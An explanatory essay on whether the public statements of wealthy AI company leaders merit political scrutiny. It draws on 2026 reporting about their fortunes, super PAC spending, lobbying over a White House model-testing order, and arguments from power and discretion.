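# Should AI company leaders' public statements face political scrutiny because of their wealth and influence?

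## Who leads the AI companies, and what does it mean to scrutinise what they say?

A few companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The founders and senior executives who control these companies, called AI lab leaders here, often speak publicly about how their products will affect jobs, science and national security, and about how governments should respond. Investors, officials and voters act on what they hear. Several of these leaders are also among the richest people alive. People disagree about whether this wealth and influence justify political scrutiny of the leaders' statements and the philosophies behind them. Political scrutiny means that citizens, journalists, legislators or officials examine a person's words because those words bear on public decisions.

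The disagreement in Washington grew through 2026. In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) described Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic bringing sweeping policy plans to a Congress with a poor record on privacy and social media law. By August, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the leaders were promoting rival plans for superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, and disagreeing over whether spreading powerful AI or containing it is the way to make it safe. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was hurrying to respond, despite the industry's increasingly urgent warnings. On 24 October, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) collected complaints about the executives from Republicans, Democrats and White House advisers.

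Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, called the industry "more out of touch with everyday Americans" than any other group he could imagine. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected to a remark by Altman and added, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had already written to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money. The phrase "please shut up" in the full headline, directed at the executives, is Axios's own, and none of the four politicians uses it in the remarks Curi quotes.

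The critics had different complaints. Some lawmakers disliked the message itself, which they said swings between prosperity and doom, sometimes within one appearance. Khanna's objection was about who decides, and it would stand even if Altman were always cheerful and consistent. The administration complained, in effect, that Amodei had said too little. Officials said he had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told the government on 8 October and then published a blog post on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

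Both companies also faced complaints that their policy positions were unclear. Anthropic had put forward a safety bill that would override state AI laws, something it had broadly opposed, and one of its policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill. The company says it opposes such an override unless rigorous federal rules exist. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York state assembly, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. OpenAI answered that it has engaged with the administration, both parties and statehouses across the country.

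### What the leaders own and what they control

Khanna's word "billionaires" fits nearly all of these people, but the fortunes it covers differ by a factor of several hundred. Most of the estimates below come from the research firm FutureSearch (2026), which used AI agents to gather evidence on the holdings of 148 prominent people in AI. It then checked its results against Forbes, Bloomberg and the Chinese rich list Hurun. FutureSearch leaves out Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg because their wealth does not come mainly from AI, so their figures come from *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) and *Mark Zuckerberg’s fortune tops $200 billion* (Witman, 2026). *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) is the source for his share of the votes at Meta, and *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is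 the source for the Anthropic figures.

| Leader | Position | Estimated wealth, autumn 2026 | Ownership and votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 | $1.04 trillion | About 4.76 billion SpaceX shares, some not yet vested | Burleigh; FutureSearch |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Over $200 billion | 13% of the company, 61% of the votes | Witman; Gioino |
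| Liang Wenfeng | Founder of DeepSeek | $44 billion | Roughly 78–82% of the company | FutureSearch |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | $26 billion | 2.5–3% of the company | FutureSearch |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | About $20 billion | About 237 million shares; with six co-founders, 50.1% of the votes | Quiroz-Gutierrez; FutureSearch |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founder of Safe Superintelligence | $14 billion | About 21% of the company, plus OpenAI shares | FutureSearch |
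| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | $3.4 billion | No direct OpenAI equity | FutureSearch |
| Mira Murati | Chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab | $3.2 billion | 15–25% of the company, with 100-fold voting rights | FutureSearch |
| Demis Hassabis | Chairman of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet | $1.8 billion | Alphabet stock awards and a small stake in its drug-discovery unit | FutureSearch |

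The numbers for Anthropic are the most reliable, because the company had to publish who owned it before it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) examined the filing in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Seven people left OpenAI to found the company in January 2021, and each still held about 1.4 percent of it. CBS News calculated in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) that each was worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The shares closed the first day at about $97, which is why FutureSearch estimates that each is worth $23 billion or more. A day later the price was back near $85. Amodei, the chief executive, holds slightly fewer shares than any of the other six.

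Anthropic's seven founders hold just over half of the votes, even though their stakes are worth $142 billion, less than half of the roughly $316 billion that Amazon and Google hold between them. The founders have this majority partly through a special Class F share, and they decide together, through a company of their own, how to vote it. Benjamin Mann, often called the eighth co-founder, has no part in that decision.

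Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is much poorer than its president, Greg Brockman. Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), a Chinese account of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, puts Brockman 45th with $25.5 billion and Altman at $3.3 billion, below the $4.4 billion needed to make the list. Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has formal control of the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

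Altman has money at stake in technology, though not directly in OpenAI. He owns about a third of the fusion company Helion, worth about $5.2 billion at face value, and he has said that his venture funds had invested in more than 400 companies (Fortune, 2025). FutureSearch puts all his holdings at $7 billion to $9 billion at face value. The lower headline figure relies on Forbes, which appears to discount private shares steeply, so the wealth of even one of the industry's most closely watched executives is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

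Hassabis shows how a leader can keep a public voice while giving up day-to-day authority. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit, oversees Google's Gemini models and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Similarly, at Meta, Alexandr Wang leads the AI laboratory and is worth about $3.3 billion, but Zuckerberg has voting control of the company. Liang, by contrast, owns most of his company and is the richest person whose money comes mainly from AI, though FutureSearch describes him as not a household name.

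All of these fortunes are mostly paper wealth. Burleigh recounts that Musk's fell from $1.32 trillion to $957 billion in eight days in June 2026, dropped to $683.6 billion at the start of August and passed $1 trillion again in October. His fortune depends largely on SpaceX, which launches rockets as well as training AI models, so nobody can say exactly how much of it comes from AI.

Some of the leaders have said they will give away most of their wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80 percent of their equity in the company to philanthropy, though the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding. In 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99 percent of their Meta shares, then worth $45 billion. A Nobel economist challenged Musk to donate his whole fortune by 2036, and Musk replied that he was going to do "something along these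 lines", according to a July 2026 Fortune headline.

A company leader can give away or sell shares without losing control. Amodei has put 4.6 million Anthropic shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He still votes those shares under proxy agreements. Meta has created a new class of stock that will let Zuckerberg sell shares and keep his voting power.

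### Five kinds of statement

It helps to separate executives' statements into five kinds, because a listener has to check each kind differently. The complaints of October 2026 treated them all alike.

- An argument is a claim offered with reasons that a hearer can check without trusting the speaker. Example: Altman's case, in a headline of 5 October on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page and in Khanna's paraphrase, that the world should accept some "bad things" from AI for the sake of its benefits.
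- Testimony is a claim that a hearer is asked to accept on the speaker's word. Example: Brockman's explanation in court, as Huxiu reports it, that a 2017 diary entry about how to reach $1 billion meant only that he hoped his efforts would be worth something.
- A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Example: Hassabis's note to his staff in August 2026, in which he wrote that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks, is close at hand.
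- A promise commits the speaker to do something. Example: the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares.
- A statement of aims tells the hearer what the speaker is trying to achieve, or which goal comes first. Example: Altman's assurance, in Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, that OpenAI's mission ranks above its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls".

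Real remarks often mix these kinds of statement. Altman's argument about bad things includes a forecast, since it works only if the benefits arrive and are large enough. A listener can follow the reasoning without knowing anything about Altman, but must still decide how far to trust his forecast. Testimony also doesn't have to be given under oath. When Anthropic says it completed its reviews of the safety incidents before it briefed the government, people outside the company are relying on its word about the timing.

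### Four degrees of scrutiny

Scrutiny also varies, mainly in how much force it has. Public criticism has the least, since anyone can make it and the leader can ignore it. Curtis's remarks to Axios are one example. Another is *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), which suggests that heavy spending at Anthropic and OpenAI, more than concern for safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown.

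Under required disclosure, a person or company must publish certain facts. The public knows the size of Amodei's stake because US securities rules made Anthropic publish a table of its main owners before it could sell shares. Mann does not appear in the table, so his stake remains unknown. Disclosure gives listeners information about the speaker without restricting what the speaker can say.

In official questioning, a legislator, regulator or other official asks a leader to explain or account for a statement, by letter, in a hearing or through an investigation. Curi reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has a developing investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI. Official questions differ from a newspaper's because the body asking them may later be able to punish.

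The most severe degree is legal penalty, where someone is fined, loses a contract or is prosecuted because of what they said. For example, a court might fine an executive for lying to investors about a product.

A reason that justifies one form of scrutiny may not justify another. If millions of people hear Altman's views on acceptable risk, and Congress may act on them, a journalist has good reason to criticise those views in print, and a committee might have reason to invite him to defend them. But his influence is no reason to fine him, because a fine requires some wrong, such as a knowing falsehood that cost somebody money. A lie to investors may deserve a penalty even when the executive is neither rich nor well known.

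Whether a given degree of scrutiny is legitimate therefore has to be decided case by case. Legitimate here means justified by reasons that people on different sides of the dispute could accept. An official's letter or a columnist's attack can be lawful but still not legitimate, if only the writer's allies would accept the reasons behind it.

### The two positions

Those who favour scrutiny argue that AI company leaders have unusual power to shape public decisions, and that much of this power comes from their wealth and their control of the companies. They conclude that citizens who must live with those decisions are entitled to examine what the leaders say, believe and stand to gain.

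Opponents of such scrutiny argue that a speaker's identity and wealth don't affect whether a claim is true or an argument is good. They say the public should judge the leaders' ideas on their merits, because attention to a speaker's fortune or philosophy distracts people from the evidence and gives officials a pretext to punish opinions they dislike.

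## How does wealth turn a leader's opinion into influence over policy?

The case for scrutiny depends on the factual claim that a few AI lab leaders' opinions affect public decisions far more than other people's do. Political scientists have tested a broader version of this claim, about rich Americans in general. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and among people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

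Gilens and Page found that support from affluent people and support from interest groups each predicted what the government did. Once they accounted for both, support from middle-income people predicted almost nothing. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did.

Other researchers think this overstates the power of the rich. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reexamined the same questions and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90 percent of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Gilens and Page had also noticed the overlap, and argued that ordinary people often get what they want only because the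 affluent want it too. That may be right, but 185 disagreements are a small sample for testing it.

Neither study measures the influence of billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile earned roughly $146,000 in 2012, much closer to a dentist's household than to Mark Zuckerberg's, and ordinary surveys reach too few billionaires to support conclusions about them. Evidence about AI lab leaders has to come from particular cases, several of which occurred in 2026.

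### Election money

Most of the AI industry's election money in 2026 went through two networks of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The larger network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

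Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was formed a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from federal campaign records that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Amodei's gift was about 0.005 percent of his estimated fortune, equivalent to $10 for a household worth $200,000.

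The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that was spent for or against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Stan's figures are slightly higher: Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

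Bores came second, and the result is hard to read as a victory for money on either side. Leading the Future had wanted him to lose, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't choose an opponent of regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and still couldn't get its candidate nominated.

The November general election went worse for the AI industry, though the headline figures mostly reflect cryptocurrency spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts crypto and AI money together. The two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites.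 Combining the two industries also obscures how AI groups distributed their money. Nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, but Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The table lists the main AI spending in the competitive races White describes and excludes crypto money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules.

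| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham, Republican, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican, from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
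| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican, from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican, from Public First | Evans lost |
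| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina, the money may even have helped Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, since she called Graham "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

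These losses show that a few million dollars can't reliably save a candidate when the public dislikes the donor's industry, but the money may still have had an effect. Republicans also did badly that night in several states where neither AI network had spent much, and nobody knows how Graham would have done without the help.

Primaries are a better place to look for influence, because fewer people vote in them and party loyalty can't decide the result. White's *Election results* lists 88 seats where crypto and AI groups had put money into the primaries, and the groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them. That rate may overstate the effect of the money since, as White points out, these groups often give modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. They do this partly to raise their success rate and partly to buy or reward loyalty. Leading the Future spent about $10 million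 on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A representative who would have won anyway may still remember who helped, but election results wouldn't show that influence.

Fear of the money could matter too. According to Sledge, the AI groups copied the method of Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, which built up a huge fund and used it to punish a few opponents and reward friends in both parties. If this works, most of the influence is over politicians whom the group never has to attack. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might drop an AI bill, and nobody outside the office would know why. But the threat has to be believable, and White thinks lawmakers have much less reason to fear Fairshake after its defeat in Ohio. The AI networks have a poor record in close races and less money than Fairshake. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million.

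### Access to officials

In a letter in early October 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal accused the Trump administration of letting technology companies weaken its plan for testing frontier models. Gold (2026) reported the letter on 6 October in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes its contents in detail.

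According to the senators, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, drafted a mandatory scheme in May. Companies would have had to submit their most advanced models for a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked any model whose risks it found unacceptable. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The administration then made the scheme voluntary and applied it to fewer models. It later cut the testing window from 90 days to 30, after Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly took their concerns to Trump. The senators rely on press reports for much of this account, so their letter doesn't independently confirm those reports.

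There is good evidence that officials were seriously considering a mandatory rule. Early in May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. The White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, then said on television that companies might release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", in remarks quoted by the advocacy group Encode AI. But some officials already preferred a system in which the government saw new models first but couldn't stop their release, so the mandatory draft may have been one option among several.

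By the third week of May, the plan was voluntary, as a leaked draft shows. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a clause from the draft that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could ask the government whether its model was powerful enough to be covered, and could then choose to share it before release so that officials and selected partners could find and fix security weaknesses. The draft allowed up to 90 days for this.

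Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called Trump that morning to object. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that officials had thought Sacks supported the order. Sacks worried that a voluntary review could later become compulsory, and that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

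Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the two men and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk replied on X, which he owns, that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had talked to Trump only after the decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Both versions could be accurate, since Trump may have decided before some of Thursday morning's calls.

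One of Axios's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". That is plausible, since on his first day back in office he scrapped Joe Biden's AI order, which required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump said he disliked parts of the new order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, which was also Sacks's argument.

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the revision shortened the review window to 30 days and made few other substantive changes. It credits senior aides with persuading him that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the order did not require companies to share information about their latest models. Pigman, citing The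 Information and other outlets, writes that companies had pushed for a 14-day window. They got most of the reduction they wanted, but it is unclear from the final number whose request produced it.

There were also respectable reasons to shorten the window. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order, and Frazier had helped to propose something similar, yet they accept that a 90-day review is a real burden on any company that takes part. They also doubt that the government's testing centre has enough resources, and cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. These points could have persuaded an official regardless of how rich the people making them were.

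The clearest evidence of unequal influence is who got to take part. Executives from three companies heard the early plans in a private briefing. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that three labs commented on a draft of the detailed testing framework during the summer, before the administration finished it. The public still hadn't seen that framework in October. Rich executives weren't the only people trying to persuade Trump. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement urged him to make testing mandatory, but he didn't.

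Warren and Blumenthal asked the administration for records of its meetings and messages with companies, the successive drafts of the order, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups or academics, and asked for replies by 19 October. The drafts and messages would help settle the main dispute by showing whether each change came before or after a company asked for it.

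Even with this much access, AI lab leaders don't get everything they ask for, and they often ask for different things. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting that Sacks opposed (Fortune, 2026), but they didn't get it in the form they had backed. When technology executives called for regulation in September, neither Trump nor Congress rushed to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). These cases suggest that a phone call from a rich executive works best when the president is already inclined to agree. Delaying a rule may also be easier than obtaining one, though a single executive order isn't enough to establish that.

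### Attention

Most people learn what AI lab leaders think from the news, and reporters have relied heavily on the industry. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. About 12 percent of the articles mentioned Musk. The study covered one country, four years before ChatGPT, so the proportions may well be different now.

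*A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They gave senators an account of AI's past and future, then used it to support some kinds of regulation and dismiss others as unworkable or even un-American. This kind of analysis can't show whether those ideas changed how any senator voted.

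A leader who gets a hearing may still not persuade anyone. The most relevant experiments on whether a speaker's position changes minds involve politicians. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler had US state legislators send their constituents letters whose contents varied at random. Some letters gave extensive arguments for the legislator's position, and others gave hardly any. Voters often adopted the position either way. If executives had the same effect, their testimony would be powerful even without good arguments.

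AI company leaders' statements probably don have the same effect as a legislator's, because people have chosen their legislator and many of them distrust technology companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55 percent of the AI experts Pew surveyed. In another Pew survey, in early 2025, 54 percent of adults had an unfavourable view of Musk and 67 percent of Zuckerberg. Musk was working for the Trump administration at the time, so some people were surely judging his politics more than his AI company.

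Such distrust limits an executive's power to persuade the public much more than his power to choose what it debates. A warning from Amodei can lead the news and prompt a senator to write to him, as Bernie Moreno did, even if most readers think the warning is wrong. And an executive the president listens to may not need the public to agree with him.

### Control of products and research

A leader can use wealth to influence policy through donations, which depend on voters responding, or lobbying, which depends on officials listening. Someone who controls an AI company can also change policy by deciding what the company does.

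Officials started work on the testing order in response to a decision by Anthropic. The company had built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and chose not to release it to the public because criminals might use it against banks, hospitals and governments. Amodei and his colleagues already had a dangerous model and were restricting who could use it, so they didn't have to convince anyone that such models might exist.

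On his podcast in May, Sacks also used Anthropic's caution as an argument against regulation. He said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. His argument depends on the companies continuing to do so voluntarily, and a company can reverse that decision if its leadership or finances change, or if a competitor releases something similar.

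The government also depends on the companies for much of what it knows about AI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements, and the June order kept participation voluntary, so a developer can decline to let officials examine a model early. Few people within the company may be able to overrule that choice, since founders hold most of the votes at both Meta and Anthropic.

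Power over AI products comes more from controlling a company than from personal wealth. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but as chief executive he has more say over its products than an outside investor with ten times his fortune. Andreessen and Horowitz can spend $50 million on elections, but that doesn't let them decide when OpenAI releases a model. Wealth and control often go together, as they do for Musk and Zuckerberg, but a critic who looks only at wealth will misjudge who has influence over AI.

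CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards in late September, amid growing calls for tighter limits. Warren and Blumenthal cite reports that Zuckerberg had a central role in shaping the agreement, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, helped bring in other companies. They object that the agreement can't replace rules the government can enforce. Until such rules exist, whether the companies follow the standards depends largely on the signers' intentions.

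## Why might a leader's beliefs be the public's business?

If AI companies follow voluntary safety standards only as long as their leaders want to, the people affected have some reason to ask what those leaders want and believe. But influence over policy doesn't automatically make someone's beliefs a public matter. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, writes that the opinions of a few technology billionaires wouldn't matter in a fully working democracy, but do in the United States because wealth buys power there.

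That remark combines several separate reasons for scrutiny. A leader may owe people an explanation of choices that affect them. His beliefs may help them predict what he will do. Or he may have more influence over what other people think than his knowledge warrants. Each reason justifies looking into different beliefs.

### The argument from power

1. People whose choices greatly affect others, in ways those others can't easily avoid, owe them an account of their reasons.
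2. AI lab leaders make choices of this kind.
3. Their reasons include some of their beliefs, such as how dangerous they think AI is.
4. So they owe the public an account of those beliefs.

The classic support for the second premise comes from *Politics and Markets*, a 1977 book by the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out the book in detail. Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in democracies. Governments lose elections when jobs disappear or growth stalls, but private companies make most of the decisions that create jobs and growth. A government usually can't order a company to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials who understand this will often defer to executives without being bribed or threatened.

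Blokland's example is the car factory Elon Musk's company Tesla built in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. Tesla planned to hire 12,000 workers initially. Federal and state politicians met Musk, and the state's economy minister posted admiring photographs of the site. Even so, environmental reviews and appeals by local groups delayed production, which was due to start in July 2021, and the factory opened in March 2022.

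Other writers would qualify Lindblom's argument. Kenworthy, in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, accepts that governments depend somewhat on business, and notes that France's government felt compelled to retreat from its nationalisation plans in the early 1980s. But he finds that few firms in rich democracies have moved abroad, because they profit from the skilled workers and infrastructure where they are. The Public Interest describes a rival view, pluralism, in which business is one interest group among many and its power varies with public opinion and the economy. AI companies probably get less of their leverage from jobs than Tesla did in Brandenburg, and more from officials' fear of falling behind China.

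Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, in *Wealth and Power* (2023), explain how a liberal might argue that executives should answer to voters, even though executives hold no public office and voters gave them no authority. Liberal societies let people pursue their own interests in private life partly on the assumption that nobody there has political power over anyone else. If a private person does have such power, the usual demand for democratic accountability applies to him too.

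This reply won't persuade everyone, because people disagree about what counts as power. Bennett and his co-editors describe a libertarian view that power in the economy means only force or fraud. On that view, a company that sells chatbots to willing customers has no power over them. But if criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are affected without having agreed to anything, and a libertarian can accept that they deserve an explanation.

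In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that companies must obey the law and, within limits, also cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly, even when this lowers their profits. He also argues that capitalists don't violate democratic norms merely by having more power than other people, but that "their willingness to exercise that power" can undermine equality.

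If Christiano is right, a leader's intentions matter as well as his resources. Suppose two executives control equally important companies. One would obey a costly safety law, and the other would get the legislature to repeal it by threatening to move his company abroad. They have the same power, but only the second endangers self-government, and citizens can't tell them apart without knowing what each is prepared to do.

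A sceptic could still say that the right response to excessive power is to limit it, whatever the powerful believe. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, argues for an upper limit on personal wealth, partly because the very rich can turn money into political influence. Her limit would apply to billionaires regardless of their opinions. Bennett and colleagues describe four broad remedies: keeping private money out of politics, regulating market failures such as monopoly, redistributing wealth, and giving workers or the public a say in how companies are run. A legislature could adopt any of these without examining what executives say or believe.

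This objection seriously weakens the argument from power. If the problem is that billionaires decide too much, as Ro Khanna's complaint implied, learning more about their philosophies won't fix it. But limits on wealth wouldn't fix all of it either, because Sam Altman could lose most of his fortune and still run OpenAI. As long as someone in his position makes decisions that affect millions of people, those people can reasonably ask him why he made them.

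The argument's first premise is about choices, so wealth matters only if it gives someone choices to make, and the argument doesn't cover every rich person with opinions. An heir to a cement fortune who thinks AI is overrated owes nobody an explanation of that view unless she does something like spend $50 million to defeat candidates who want AI regulation. A union leader who can close a country's ports, or a foundation president who decides which AI safety research gets money, also owes an explanation of their views, even if they aren't rich.

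### The argument from discretion

1. Where the law leaves a decision to one person, what that person believes helps to determine the decision.
2. The law leaves AI lab leaders some decisions with serious consequences for the public.
3. People have good reason to try to predict decisions that could seriously affect them.
4. So they have good reason to examine the beliefs that bear on those decisions.

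This argument doesn't depend on the leaders having too much power or owing the public anything. A libertarian who wants no new regulation could accept it, just as an investor might study a chief executive's views before buying shares.

Lindblom also gave reasons to accept the second premise. As Blokland explains, customers can refuse to buy a product, but the company decides what to offer them. Managers must also choose technologies, locations and investments before they know what customers will want. The market doesn't determine whether they should aim for profit next year or in ten years.

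AI company leaders keep some of this freedom despite competition, because only a few companies build frontier models, and at some of them the founders have enough votes to resist impatient shareholders. Some economists would answer that competition removes most of the freedom, because a company that passes up profit will lose to one that doesn't. If that were true of AI, a leader's beliefs would predict very little. But Anthropic chose to keep Mythos from the public despite the competition it faced, though it may have had commercial reasons as well as safety reasons.

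A simplified example shows how a leader's beliefs can decide such a choice. Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Its testers estimate a 2 percent chance that criminals will use the model to cause a disaster if the company releases it now. Spending three more months on safeguards would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. But during those months a rival might release an equally capable model without the safeguards, which would put the chance back at 2 percent.

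If *q* is the probability that the rival releases its model, the risk after waiting is 2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) percent. One executive thinks the rival is very likely to release and sets *q* at 0.9. By her estimate, waiting lowers the risk from 2 percent to 1.85 percent, a reduction of only 0.15 percentage points. A second executive thinks the rival would probably wait too and sets *q* at 0.2, so he estimates that waiting lowers the risk to 0.8 percent, a reduction of 1.2 points.

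Delay also has a downside, since hospitals and businesses would have to wait for a useful product. Suppose both executives think a three-month delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least one point. The first will release the model and the second will hold it back, even though they have the same test results and obey the same law. A third executive might agree with the second about the rival but care twice as much about the lost benefits. She would release the model, because she would need a cut of at least two points to justify waiting.

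The first two executives disagree about what a competitor will do, which is a question of fact. The third disagrees with the second about values. Predicting her decision requires knowing how she weighs a small chance of disaster against nearly certain benefits, which is a philosophical belief. None of the three would decide differently because of an opinion about income tax or the afterlife, unless it changed their estimates or how they weighed risks against benefits.

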